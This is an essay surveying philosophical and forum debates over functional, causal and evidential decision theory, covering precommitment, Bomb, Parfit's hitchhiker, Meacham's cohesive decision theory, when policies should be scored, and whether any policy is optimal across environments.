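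MacAskill tries to show that judging acts by prior expectations is absurd in ordinary life too. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and found you prefer hummus. MacAskill says that, by your prior expectations, you should order avocado. Demski replies that one evaluates a policy in advance, not a single act, and "order whichever I turn out to like" beats "order avocado". An agent that chooses by its prior can still use what it learns. It acts differently from other agents only when someone else's behaviour depends on what it would do with the information, as in Bomb.

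Another exchange under the critique concerns people who care only about themselves. If the predictor's simulation also saw a bomb, you might be the simulation, in which case your choice cannot hurt you. A person who cares only about "me, here" would reason that the choice matters to them only if they are real, and would take Right. One commenter points out that the same person, before opening their eyes, would have wanted to bind themselves to Left. Another replies that they did not bind themselves, and that with those values it is rational for them to take Right now. The first commenter agrees, so two people sympathetic to updateless reasoning give up the second premise when the agent is selfish in this way.

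### Executing a plan and making a decision

Schwarz objects to FDT with a case that doesn't need such long odds. Suppose a secret would ruin you, and you can keep it by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. She predicts people's responses extremely reliably, though not infallibly, and you are certain you will never be in such a position again. Schwarz says of course you should pay. If you were the kind of person who refuses, you would probably not have been blackmailed, but you can no longer choose to avoid the blackmail. He admits that this is not much of an argument, since FDT's defenders have the opposite reaction and neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

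In Schwarz's view, a bound agent is an automaton by the time it reaches the boxes and decides nothing there. A rational agent might end up one-boxing in this way, but he thinks nobody can rationally decide to one-box. This makes the second premise ambiguous, because "behaving as though one had precommitted" can mean just making the same outward movements. An unbound agent can do that, but it has to deliberate first, with the open boxes in front of it, and the first premise does not cover that deliberation.

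Schwarz also thinks there is a less radical way to get the benefits. Someone who is so proud that they would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than give in will refuse, and that refusal is rational by CDT's standard because it gets them what they most want. Two clones in a prisoner's dilemma will both cooperate if each cares about the other's prison sentence as much as her own. For a world like ours, Schwarz would rather build a CDT agent that cares about other people than an FDT agent. The CDT agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise. The proposal would not help an agent whose goals are already fixed, such as a selfish hitchhiker who would have done better to be proud or grateful but is still selfish when he reaches the cash machine.

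Even if the argument from precommitment is sound, it does not support everything FDT recommends. In Procreation, another of Schwarz's cases, you are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make your life miserable. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the output of FDT were "don't", you might well not exist, and you prefer a miserable existence to none. FDT therefore recommends having children, and FDT agents in this position live much worse lives than CDT agents. No promise or device of yours could have influenced your father, so a causal agent would never have wanted to bind itself to having children. One of Schwarz's readers objected that if father and son must choose alike, the case leads to an infinite regress of fathers. Schwarz replied that he meant only that their choices would probably match.

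### Gauthier, McClennen and Greene

People who accept the second premise tend to start by objecting that, if it is false, rational agents will foreseeably do worse than irrational ones with the same information and goals. McClennen described his book as an argument for "rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability".

The philosopher David Gauthier illustrated the complaint with two farmers, adapting a passage from David Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and the other's a week or so later, and both would do better if they harvested together. But whoever gets help first gains nothing by returning it, and a neighbour who foresees this will not help. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier proposed that a rational person would be a "constrained maximiser", someone disposed to keep mutually beneficial agreements with others of the same kind. He held that if it is rational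 to adopt a disposition for making decisions, it is rational to act on it. This is nearly the second premise, and Schwarz criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for not mentioning him.

Gauthier later made an exception for plans that would be disastrous to carry out. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994) he held that one should carry out a plan only if one still expects to do better by carrying it out than if one had never adopted it. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help passes this test, because he does better when they harvest both fields together than when each harvests alone. So does the hitchhiker, who loses $1,000 but survives. Someone whose threat of retaliation failed to deter anyone does not pass if retaliating would leave them worse off than never having made the threat.

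The test lets a person who planned to take Left abandon the plan on seeing a bomb, because without the plan they would have lost only $100. But the predictor in Bomb forecasts what people do when they see a bomb. She will foresee that someone who follows Gauthier's later rule takes Right, so the plan will never save that person $100. In the mechanical blackmail problem, a resolution to refuse that lapses when the letter arrives is a disposition to pay, so it attracts letters. Under Gauthier's limit, the second premise therefore holds for assurances but not for deterrence.

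McClennen's resolute choice covers only plans that an agent has actually made. Greene objects that it therefore doesn't help in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent hears about the prediction too late to make such a plan. McClennen noticed this gap. In a footnote, he left open the possibility that the relevant plan might be the one the agent would have made if it had considered the question, but he did not develop the idea.

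Greene develops it in a theory he calls inceptive maximisation, on which an agent should do whatever belongs to the plan that would have maximised expected utility at the beginning, whether or not anyone made that plan. (What counts as the beginning is a separate problem.) He calculates expected utility causally, so his agent pays the driver but does not give up smoking on account of the lesion.

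Greene's case for the theory rests on his view of rationality. Most philosophers, he says, begin with axioms that seem intuitively right and only later ask how well agents who obey them do. Greene would judge decisions by their reliability, as one might judge methods of forming beliefs. A decision is rational if it is of a kind that reliably produces what the agent values, given what it believes. On this success-first view, the second premise needs no separate proof, because the plan that does best is rational exactly when the acts that make it up are. Greene adds that people who follow the standard rules will keep getting bad results in open Newcomb problems, which he thinks are common in bargaining, parole hearings and marriage. He expects these people to change their rules, given enough time and variety. Schwarz's point about pride and sympathy is a reason to doubt this prediction, because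 people might change what they care about instead.

A critic can grant that rationality ought to be useful and still ask whether this usefulness belongs to the plan or the act. Someone who has seen the bomb can believe both that planning to take Left is reliably profitable and that taking Left now is certainly fatal. Greene needs to show that reliability across cases takes priority over what the agent knows about this one. Readers not already drawn to the success-first view will probably feel that he has assumed this priority.

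### Is being unable to bind oneself an excuse?

Causal decision theorists have long answered the taunt "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" with Allan Gibbard and William Harper's reply that if a predictor richly rewards irrationality, the irrational will be rich. Greene thinks this misdescribes the predictor. If a causal agent would feel terrible guilt about cheating the driver, paying is rational for him by CDT's own standard, and the driver still rescues him. She rescues anyone who will pay, whether or not paying is rational for them.

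Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offered a different explanation in their 2004 paper "Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding". In one of their cases, which involves no predictor, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them all to Eve within two minutes. A piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and the whole apple 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, and expulsion is worth −10 to her. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any one piece cannot change whether the total is finite or infinite, so she should take each piece she is offered. She takes them all and ends up at −9, when she could have had 0 by refusing them all. If she could bind herself, she would commit to taking some large finite number of pieces and stay in Eden.

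Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that nothing is wrong with Eve's decision rule. They hold that rational agents who cannot bind themselves can be exploited in certain situations, and that this is bad luck for the agents. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, generalizes this as the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who cannot bind themselves, the result does not count against the theory. The three had not put it in those words, but they confirmed to him that it was their view.

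Meacham distinguishes two possible meanings of "being able to bind oneself". The first is having extra options, so that at every point the agent can choose an act that takes it straight to wherever a given strategy would lead. The second is having enough willpower to always carry out one's plans. Only the extra options help in the way that Arntzenius and his colleagues describe. An agent with perfect willpower that carries out a plan contrary to its decision theory has stopped following the theory.

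On this principle, the poverty of EDT agents who face transparent boxes would not count against EDT, since they would bind themselves to one-boxing if they could. Arntzenius has another case in which EDT agents lose money. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1, and before each bet an infallible predictor announces whether you will win it. Whatever the announcement, an EDT agent prefers to back the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if it wins and loses less if it loses. The agent can therefore expect to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the announcements, backs the Yankees and can expect to gain $7. An EDT agent that could bind itself before the announcements would back the Yankees too, so the principle would also excuse its losses.

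CDT gains less from the excuse. If the predictor made her forecast before a causal agent was born, that agent can never bind itself in time and still gets only $1,000. The principle does help CDT in other cases, including Satan's Apple.

Meacham rejects the principle because giving an agent the option of binding itself changes the decision problem. If Eve would have been all right had she been able to bind herself, that shows only that she would have been all right in a different problem. He compares this to a defence of CDT in a case called Death in Damascus, where a man must choose between two cities and Death, who predicts his movements, is waiting in the one he will choose. The defence is that the man would have a 50% chance of living if he could choose by tossing a coin whose fall Death cannot foresee. He would be better off with such a coin, just as he would be if he were omniscient,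 but nobody thinks the benefits of omniscience excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who lack it.

Greene jokingly makes the same objection by imagining a causal agent charming enough to talk the driver into rescuing him. That agent would also do well in the desert, but it does not follow that the driver leaves other causal agents behind because they lack charm. Schwarz has more sympathy for Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. He is inclined to think that an ideally rational agent could bind itself, just as he has argued elsewhere that it could randomise. That may be true of ideal agents, but Meacham wants decision theory to tell agents like ourselves what to do, and we often have no way to bind ourselves or randomise.

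### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham accepts a weaker excuse, that a rule should not be criticized for failing to avoid a bad result if no rule could avoid it without binding. To show that this does not rescue standard decision theory, he needs a rule that avoids the disasters for agents who cannot bind themselves. He constructs *cohesive decision theory*, which tells an agent to do what it would have bound itself to do if it had been able.

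It works with comprehensive strategies. A comprehensive strategy (CS) is a function that assigns to every decision problem one of the acts available in it, where a decision problem consists of the agent's current credences (its degrees of belief), its current utilities and its available acts. The "cohesive expected utility" of a strategy is

CoEU(CS) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : CS) × iu(wᵢ)

The sum runs over all possible worlds wᵢ, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. The colon is a placeholder. Reading it as ordinary conditional probability gives an evidential version of the theory, and reading it as a causal kind of supposition gives a causal version. The agent should perform the act picked out by a comprehensive strategy that maximises the sum.

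Standard theories depend only on the agent's current credences, current utilities and available acts, and Meacham shows that a cohesive theory can have this form as well. His second version is

CoEU₂(CS) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : CS) × u(wⱼ)

Here u is the agent's current utility function, and cr(icᵢ) is its current credence that its initial credences were icᵢ. An agent that is unsure where it started therefore averages over the possibilities. The third version coordinates different agents as well as different moments in one agent's life. A global comprehensive strategy (GCS) gives every possible agent a comprehensive strategy, and its value is

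GCoEU(GCS) = Σᵢ cr(oupᵢ) Σⱼ oupᵢ(wⱼ : GCS) × u(wⱼ)

where oup stands for the objective "ur-prior", the credences that anyone ought to have with no evidence whatsoever. Each agent then does its own part in the best global strategy. How to understand initial credences in the first two versions is a further question, on which Meacham offers several answers.

Cohesive decision theory builds the second premise into the rule. Unlike McClennen's theory, it requires no willpower, foresight or past resolution. Meacham reports that several people asked him why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences rather than its current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory prescribes, the questioner is already assuming that standard theory is correct. If it means what cohesive decision theory prescribes, the agent is already doing what is reasonable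 by its current credences. He thinks the only fair way to choose between the theories is to see which gives better verdicts.

This reply works against anyone who thinks maximising present expectations is too obvious to need defending. But the second premise still depends on verdicts about cases, and Meacham admits that some of his theory's verdicts are odd. On the evidential versions, an agent should take only one transparent box even when it can see money in both. His other example is an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar and believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy from the start is to go and not drink, so on his theory she should go, even though she thinks she will probably drink. The rule evaluates strategies as if the agent were certain to keep to them. Someone who acts on the commitment they would have made has to ask whether they would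 have kept it, and for people that is often in doubt.

Meacham concludes that cohesive decision theory is more attractive once we reject the Binding Principle. He does not claim that the theory is correct, and he concludes that some form of standard theory may still be the most plausible overall.

### One question or two

Schmied thinks the dispute over the second premise has been unnecessary, because which commitments an agent should make is a separate question from whether the act that keeps a commitment is rational. Decision theory deals with acts, while Schmied calls the study of which commitments are good "commitment theory" or, more provocatively, the study of how we should force our future selves to be irrational. Someone who has made the "great commitment" can believe, when facing the bomb, that taking Left is irrational, and still take it out of loyalty to their past self.

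Schmied illustrates this with a variant of Bomb in which taking the safe box sprays the living room with glitter that takes a few hours to clean up. The character rages at the predictor, weeps, reaches for the safe box and finds that they cannot break the commitment. The scene makes taking Left, the box with the bomb, psychologically imaginable. Schmied counts this as an advantage over Meacham's theory, which is a theory of rational acts and so implies that burning to death is rational. MacAskill's global CDT also separates the two questions, but Schmied objects that it splits a single idea, acting as one would have precommitted to act, into verdicts on dispositions, rules, plans and so on.

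Wei Dai, whose forum posts did much to develop the idea of updatelessness, replied that Schmied was asking people to stop contesting what "rational" means to make the recommendations easier to accept. He admitted he was confused about what the word implies, but he considers rationality a central part of what we ought to do. He did not want to concede that we should force ourselves to be irrational until someone had ruled out a more elegant account, on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied answered that one could just as well speak of two facets of rationality, since people already distinguish the choice between CDT and EDT from the choice of whether to be updateless. Wei Dai still worried that a compromise adopted to persuade people would leave the concepts more fragmented in the long run.

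Whether we call paying "rational" affects what some agents have reason to do. Under Schmied's division, a selfish hitchhiker who never made the great commitment has no reason to pay, because paying is irrational according to decision theory and he has no committed past self to be loyal to. Making the commitment at the cash machine would not help, because he has already been rescued and has no selfish reason to let it cover this driver. Under the kind of account Wei Dai hopes for, he should pay because paying is rational.

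## The moment from which a policy is scored

Whether the hitchhiker does better by paying depends on whether we calculate from the desert or from the cash machine, and people who disagree about whether he should pay often disagree about which calculation to use. In the LessWrong thread under the post by the user "the gears to ascension", the commenter JBlack describes a game in which both calculations are easy.

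The agent comes to a transparent box that holds either $1 or $100, and it can take the money or leave it. A perfect predictor has already filled the box. If she expected the agent to leave a $1 box, she put in $100 with 99% probability and $1 otherwise. If she expected it to take the $1, she put in $1 with 99% probability and $100 otherwise. What it would do with $100 makes no difference to her, so any sensible agent takes $100 when it sees it. That leaves two policies to compare. Before the agent sees the box,

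expected payoff of leaving $1 = 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $0 = $99

expected payoff of taking $1 = 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $100 = $1.99

Once the agent has seen $1 in the box, leaving it yields $0 and taking it yields $1, so the ranking reverses. The same reversal would occur with a predictor far less accurate than 99%. If the predictor followed her rule with probability q, leaving the $1 would be worth 100q dollars in advance and taking it 100 − 99q dollars, so leaving it would be better in advance whenever q was above about 50.25%.

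According to JBlack, an EDT agent has a separate problem for each amount. By the time it chooses, it has ruled out the other amount, so the predictor's rule no longer affects its calculation and it takes the money either way. An FDT agent has a single problem, which is to choose a function from what it sees ($1 or $100) to what it does (take or leave). The best function leaves $1 and takes $100.

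### Five scenarios

jacob_cannell objects that this comparison mixes up three different environments. The agent may be looking at $1, or looking at $100, or about to look and able to bind itself first. Tapatakt adds two more, in which the agent is about to look but cannot bind itself, or learns the rules only when it already sees the box. In the table, the last three rows give expectations from just before the agent looks.

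| The agent's situation | EDT agent | FDT agent | Which does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees $1 | $1 | $0 | EDT |
| Sees $100 | $100 | $100 | Neither |
| About to look, can bind itself | $99 | $99 | Neither |
| About to look, cannot bind itself | $1.99 | $99 | FDT |
| Learns the rules only on seeing the box | $1.99 | $99 | FDT |

An EDT agent that can bind itself commits to leaving $1, and it would pay up to $97.01 for the ability to bind itself, even after the predictor had filled the box. A CDT agent would pay only before the box was filled, as the case of Son of CDT showed.

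jacob_cannell accepts the first three rows and disputes the other two. Their objection to the fourth row is the one they make about binding in general, that nobody could build an FDT agent without using something that amounts to a binding device. Their objection to the last row is about whose knowledge the score should reflect.

### Scoring after the observation

jacob_cannell, who would compare decision theories only in identical situations, treats what the agent has already seen as part of the situation. When there is $1 in the box, the universe with $1 in it is "now all that exists", so gains in other universes should not count. Some agents really do end up looking at $1, and every one of them would leave richer by taking it.

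It is reasonable to require that the agents be compared in identical situations, but this does not favour scoring from the later moment. Two agents that are about to look and cannot bind themselves also face the same predictor with the same options, and the FDT agent still expects $97.01 more. EDT wins only if we also assume that possibilities stop counting once the agent has ruled them out. An EDT agent already chooses that way, so it can hardly lose by that standard. Scoring from before the observation has the same defect, but it favours FDT, because an FDT agent chooses from that standpoint.

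This circularity may be why the argument has gone on so long even though neither side has made an arithmetical mistake. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Schmied quotes in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suspects that much of the dispute between academic decision theorists and LessWrong writers comes from a semantic disagreement about what the project of decision theory is.

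### Scoring before the observation

Tapatakt replies that seeing $1 is only part of the situation, because an agent gets there only by playing the game, and the rules make no sense without the earlier stage. Tapatakt compares choosing a policy to choosing between two bets on a die, one that wins on a 6 and one that wins on 1 through 5. Calling the FDT agent inferior because it loses when it sees $1 is like preferring the bet on 6 because it does better when the die lands on 6.

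The comparison suits this game well because the predictor is never wrong, whereas in Bomb the person facing the bomb is the victim of a wrong prediction. An FDT agent that sees $1 has had bad luck, which happens 1% of the time under a policy that otherwise pays $100. But Demski's gambler has a bet that is over once the die has landed, while the agent can still take the dollar.

Tapatakt answers that the agent has, in effect, already decided, because the predictor would have foreseen any change of mind. This answer is correct about the odds, as is the defence of taking the bomb, but neither gives an agent that is still deliberating a reason to care about those odds now.

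Tapatakt also offers the simulation argument made about Bomb, which works even if one scores the act after the observation. An agent that sees $1 may be a model that the predictor is running to make her forecast. Suppose the agent cares how much the real agent gets, and let m be its probability of being the model. If it is the model, leaving the $1 raises the real agent's expected payoff by at least $97. If it is real, leaving the $1 costs $1. Leaving the $1 is therefore better, even for a CDT agent, once m is a little above 1%. As with Bomb, the argument is weaker for agents that care only about themselves, and it fails if the predictor runs no model that the agent could mistake for itself.

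The case for scoring in advance is easier to see with a population of agents than with the die. If 10,000 FDT agents play, about 9,900 see $100 and 100 see $1, and together they collect $990,000. If 10,000 EDT agents play, the proportions are reversed and they collect $19,900. Yet among agents that see $1, the EDT agents do better, and among agents that see $100, the two kinds do equally well. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Another commenter, CronoDAS, mentions the standard medical example, in which one treatment for kidney stones has the better overall record but is worse when patients with stones of the same size are compared. A doctor should make that comparison, because the treatment doesn't affect how large the stone was beforehand. In JBlack's game, however, what an agent would do with $1 helps determine which amount it sees, so comparing only agents that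 see the same amount leaves out most of what the policy achieves.

That is a good reason to score in advance when choosing what kind of agent to be, though someone who already sees $1 can reply that they no longer face that choice. But the top row of the table is less of an independent win for EDT than it appears. Tapatakt points out that an FDT agent would take the $1 if it knew that some powerful being had deceived the predictor by swapping it in for the agent she had examined. So if we treat "sees $1" as a complete environment, in which nobody's forecast of this agent affected the box, both agents take the dollar and the row is a tie. The FDT agent loses only when the forecast is part of the problem, and then the score leaves out the stage at which its policy helped it.

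### Whose knowledge counts

The agent in the last row sees a box without any context, then learns the rules and chooses. The FDT agent's score is $99 only if the scorer starts from before the agent saw the box and uses knowledge of the coming game that the agent didn't have. jacob_cannell thinks the score should use only what the agent knew. Before seeing the box, it could have been in any of infinitely many situations. Most of these have no predictor, and others have an unreliable predictor or reversed rules. In jacob_cannell's view, the universes that lead to this game are an infinitesimal part of the total, and opposite ones probably cancel them out. Recommending FDT because of them may therefore be a form of Pascal's mugging, in which someone acts on a tiny chance of a large gain.

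The agent's own prior should decide what it would have committed to, but a low probability for JBlack's game is not enough to remove the reason for leaving $1 there. If the agent gives the game probability t, a policy of leaving $1 in it adds t × $97.01 to the agent's expected payoff, which is positive however small t is. The policy also costs nothing in most of the alternatives that jacob_cannell lists, because Tapatakt's FDT agent leaves $1 only if the rules are like those of this game. With no predictor, it takes the dollar. If the rules are reversed, so that the predictor favours agents that would take $1, both agents take it and expect $99.01. Other environments can cancel the gain only if they penalise the agent for what it would do in JBlack's game, or for being an FDT agent at all, and the agent gives them enough weight in its prior.

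### When the moment makes no difference

In most problems nobody has to choose a moment, because the policy that looks best in advance also looks best afterwards. Writing out the value of a policy shows why. For simplicity, suppose the agent makes one observation and then acts once. Let π be its policy and π(x) the act that the policy assigns to observation x. The value of the policy is

V(π) = Σₑ P(e) Σₓ P(x | e, π) × u(e, x, π(x), π)

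Here P(e) is the prior probability of environment e. The *observation term*, P(x | e, π), is the probability that an agent with policy π observes x in that environment. The *payoff term*, u, is the payoff the agent can then expect. It contains both π(x), the act the agent performs, and the whole policy π, because the payoff may also depend on what the agent would have done after a different observation or on what a predictor expects it to do.

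Now suppose that the policy has no influence on the chance of any observation, and influences the payoff only through the act the agent performs. The extra πs drop out, and one can group the sum by observation:

V(π) = Σₓ [ Σₑ P(e) × P(x | e) × u(e, x, π(x)) ]

Each bracket now contains only one of the policy's acts, so the agent can choose the best act for each observation separately. By Bayes' rule, P(e) × P(x | e) equals P(x) × P(e | x). The bracket is therefore P(x) multiplied by the payoff the agent would expect from π(x) after seeing x and updating its beliefs. Since P(x) is the same whatever the agent does, the act that makes the bracket largest is also the act that looks best after the observation. A binding device would not help, because the agent would only bind itself to do what it was going to do anyway. The one exception is an observation with zero probability, because an agent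 planning in advance has no reason to care what it would do then.

For example, suppose a stranger tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put $1 or $100 in the box. Before the agent looks, always taking the money is worth $50.50 on average, and taking the $100 but leaving the $1 is worth $50. Leaving the $1 is a mistake both before the agent looks, when it costs 50 cents on average, and after the agent sees the $1, when it costs a dollar.

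The derivation assumes that the agent has a single prior and maximises expected utility. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) shows that if the agent instead has a set of probability distributions and guards against the worst of them, the best choice before an observation can differ from the best choice after it, even without a predictor. In the paper's example, an agent sees a number X and must then guess another number, Y. Each is either 0 or 1, and a wrong guess gives a loss of 1. The agent knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3, but not how X and Y are related. Before it sees X, its best plan is to guess 1 regardless, which has an expected loss of 1/3. Suppose it then sees that X is 0. For all it knows, X always matches Y, in which case Y is certainly 0, or X is always the opposite of Y, in which case Y is certainly 1. To guard against the worst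 case, it now guesses by tossing a coin, which has an expected loss of 1/2. The same thing happens if X is 1. The agent can foresee this, so it would want to bind itself beforehand to guessing 1.

Grünwald and Halpern explain the reversal by imagining that a hostile bookie picks the distribution. If he must pick before anyone sees X, guessing 1 is the right strategy both before and after the observation. If he can wait until he has seen X, tossing a coin is right at both times. The agent appears inconsistent because it plans for one game and then plays the other. With only one distribution, the bookie has nothing to pick and the conflict disappears.

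### How a predictor breaks the split

In Grünwald and Halpern's framework, the agent's loss depends only on its act and the state of the world, so their result for a single distribution does not extend to problems with predictors. Yudkowsky and Soares give a related condition under which EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend the same act, which is that the act causes everything correlated with it. A predictor's forecast violates this condition because it is correlated with the act but not caused by it.

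In JBlack's game, the payoff term doesn't break the split, because the agent gets whatever money it takes, regardless of what it would have done elsewhere. The observation term does, because the chance of seeing $1 is 1% for an agent that would leave it and 99% for an agent that would take it. Switching from taking to leaving gains 0.98 × $100, or $98, because the agent sees $100 more often. It loses 0.99 × $1, or 99 cents, because the agent no longer collects the $1 when it sees it. The net gain is $97.01, as before. Scoring the policies after the agent has seen $1 sets the chance of seeing $1 to 100% for both, so the comparison includes only the lost dollar.

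The ordinary Newcomb problem, in which box B is opaque, breaks the split in the other place. The agent sees the same closed box whatever its policy, so the observation term is always 1. But what it gets depends on the predictor's forecast as well as on its act. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the expected payoffs are

| | Takes B only | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor examined an agent whose policy is to take B only | $990,000 | $991,000 |
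| Predictor examined an agent whose policy is to take both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Before the forecast, a CDT agent compares the top left figure with the bottom right one and would bind itself to taking one box. After the forecast, it compares the figures within a row and takes both boxes. The agent observes nothing new before it chooses, so its preference changes only because the predictor has made her forecast.

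An EDT agent takes one box whether it chooses before or after the forecast, so it does not need a binding device in this problem. It does need one in JBlack's game, where its policy affects what it will see. It would also need one if its payoff after one observation depended on what it would have done after a different one.

A similar difficulty arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which acts to take. The usual methods assume that the environment stays the same whatever policy the program follows. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) discusses "policy-dependent" environments, in which the policy directly affects the rewards or how one state leads to the next. It cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about programs that learn a value for each act. In these environments, such programs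 can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that still looks best to an agent that expects to follow it, and they may never reach the best policy.

One-boxing is not ratifiable in this sense, as the top row of the table shows. If the predictor can foresee a program's usual choice but not its occasional experiments, a program that has learned to take only box B gets about $1,000 more on average when it tries taking both. It will therefore start taking both more often, and the predictor will start leaving box B empty.

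## Why no policy is best in every environment

Even if everyone agreed to score policies before the agent observes anything, they would still have to choose an environment to score them in. A policy that does well with an accurate predictor may do badly with a poor one, and an agent often has to act without knowing which it faces. Let V(e, π) be the payoff that an agent with policy π can expect in environment e. Someone who calls π optimal may mean that it is

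- *best in each environment*: for every e, V(e, π) is at least as high as V(e, ρ) for any rival policy ρ;
- *undominated*: no rival does at least as well as π in every environment and better in some;
- *best on average*: no rival has a higher value of Σₑ P(e) × V(e, π), where P(e) is the prior probability of e.

A policy that was best in every environment would also meet the other two standards under any prior. If universal precommitment were such a policy, an agent could safely adopt it without knowing anything about the problems it would face.

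### Two drivers

If two policies prescribe different acts, a and b, after some observation x, neither policy dominates the other. In one possible environment, every agent sees x and gets $1 for doing a and nothing for doing b. In another, every agent sees x but the payoffs are reversed. Each policy therefore earns more than the other in one of these environments. Tossing a coin between a and b earns 50 cents on average in both environments, so it doesn't dominate either policy.

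This construction works for every pair of policies, so each policy does better than any given rival in some environment and worse in another. No policy is therefore best in every environment, and none is dominated. Universal precommitment is undominated, but so is a policy of paying every blackmailer.

Neither environment contains a predictor, and neither depends on how the agent thinks. Less artificial pairs are easy to find. Suppose one driver in the desert can tell perfectly who will pay her $1,000 after a rescue, and rescues only those people. Another rescues everyone who promises to pay, without judging whether they mean it. With the first driver, an agent that will pay does better than one that won't, because it survives. With the second, it ends up $1,000 poorer than an agent that promises to pay but keeps the money. If the agent cannot tell the drivers apart, no policy is best with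 both.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have proved a general version of this result for agents that act many times. It concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises its expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. Hutter showed in 2002 that AIXI is undominated, or "Pareto optimal". But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in a broad enough class of environments. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the class of all computable environments is broad enough.

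The proof gives each policy a set of "buddy environments" that reward it and punish its rivals. A rival that supposedly dominates the policy must act differently from it after some history. A buddy environment leads the agent through that history, then rewards the act that the policy prescribes and punishes any other. The environment is computable even if the policy is not, because its program needs to contain only that one history and one act.

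Being best on average is a more demanding standard than being undominated. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* shows that a policy with the highest average is always undominated if every environment has some weight, because a policy that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher average. The complete class theorems show roughly the converse, that under suitable conditions every undominated policy is best on average for some prior. *Complete Class* recommends these theorems as a more purely consequentialist foundation for decision theory than the usual ones. But when every policy is undominated, they are little help in choosing one. For example, paying is best for an agent that is sure it has met the driver who reads people, while keeping the money is best for an agent that is sure it has met the trusting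 driver.

### Predictors that punish a decision theory

The environments so far have responded only to what agents do. An environment that also responds to how they decide can give two agents different payoffs even if they always act alike. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with "alphabetical decision theory", which picks the action that comes first in the alphabet. It does poorly in most problems, but very well if a reliable predictor rewards the agents that follow it and punishes everyone else.

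In the LessWrong thread, jacob_cannell describes a similar threat to FDT. In their version of the $1 or $100 box, the message explaining the rules comes from an "anti-Omega" (Omega is the forum's traditional name for a predictor) who punishes agents like FDT agents. Tapatakt accepts that FDT loses here, but replies that one can punish any other type of agent in the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede the same point in their paper. They grant that agents can be punished for using a particular decision procedure, and that no decision theory is safe from this. They write that no theory outperforms all the others in all settings, and that "dominance of that form is impossible."

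When causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, they are treating her as a predictor of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares answer, much as Greene does, that she does not care how an agent reaches its decision. They also think that "this problem rewards irrationality" can explain a theory's isolated success only when there is independent evidence that the theory is bad. There is such evidence against alphabetical decision theory, which gives bad answers almost everywhere else. The two sides disagree about whether FDT also gives bad answers, so its critics cannot assume that it does.

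### What makes a problem fair

After giving up dominance, Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT appears to be superior to CDT and EDT in all problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand, which they call fair problems. They have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they add that no one has yet formalised fairness satisfactorily.

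A short argument supports the claim, at least for the version of FDT that picks whole policies. In a fair problem, the outcome by definition depends only on behaviour, so some function f gives the expected payoff of each policy, and f is the same for every agent. An agent that knows f can choose the policy π* with the highest expected payoff. Any other agent follows some policy π and has an expected payoff of f(π), which is at most f(π*).

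If the agent's beliefs must be accurate, the two drivers pose separate problems. An FDT agent that knows which driver it has met pays the one who reads people and doesn't pay the trusting one, so it does as well as any other agent in both. More generally, an agent may lose if it mistakes one fair problem for another that looks the same but rewards the opposite act. The claim does not cover that loss, because the agent's belief was false.

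"Accurate" has to mean something like having the right probabilities. It can't require certainty about everything, because Yudkowsky and Soares's own predictors make mistakes at random. Suppose a fair coin decides which driver comes, and the agent gives each a probability of one half. Its beliefs are accurate, and the problem now includes the coin. Paying costs $1,000 with either driver, while refusing to pay costs $500,000 on average, so an FDT agent pays. If the trusting driver turns up, the FDT agent ends up $1,000 worse off than a CDT agent. So even in a fair problem, FDT is supposed to win on average under the correct probabilities, and it can still lose in one of the environments the agent thought possible.

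This guarantee doesn't hold if the agent's probabilities are wrong. An FDT agent that is wrongly sure the trusting driver can read it gives her $1,000 for nothing, while a CDT agent keeps the money whatever it believes about her. An FDT agent also needs accurate beliefs about what depends on its decision.

The requirement that outcomes depend only on behaviour is meant to exclude the anti-Omega and the predictor who rewards alphabetical decision theory. In *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky says it is fair to pay an agent $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y, because the agent's reason for choosing X doesn't affect the payment. It is unfair to pay the $10 only if the agent chose X because X comes before Y in the alphabet, and nothing if it chose X because it wanted the money.

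This requirement may also exclude Procreation, the case that Schwarz uses against FDT. In Procreation, your existence depends on whether your father chose to have children, and his choice matches yours only because he followed the same theory. A CDT agent with the same father could choose not to have children without casting doubt on its own existence. FDT's defenders can therefore call the problem unfair. But they would be excluding a case in which nobody set out to punish FDT, which seems harder to justify than excluding the anti-Omega.

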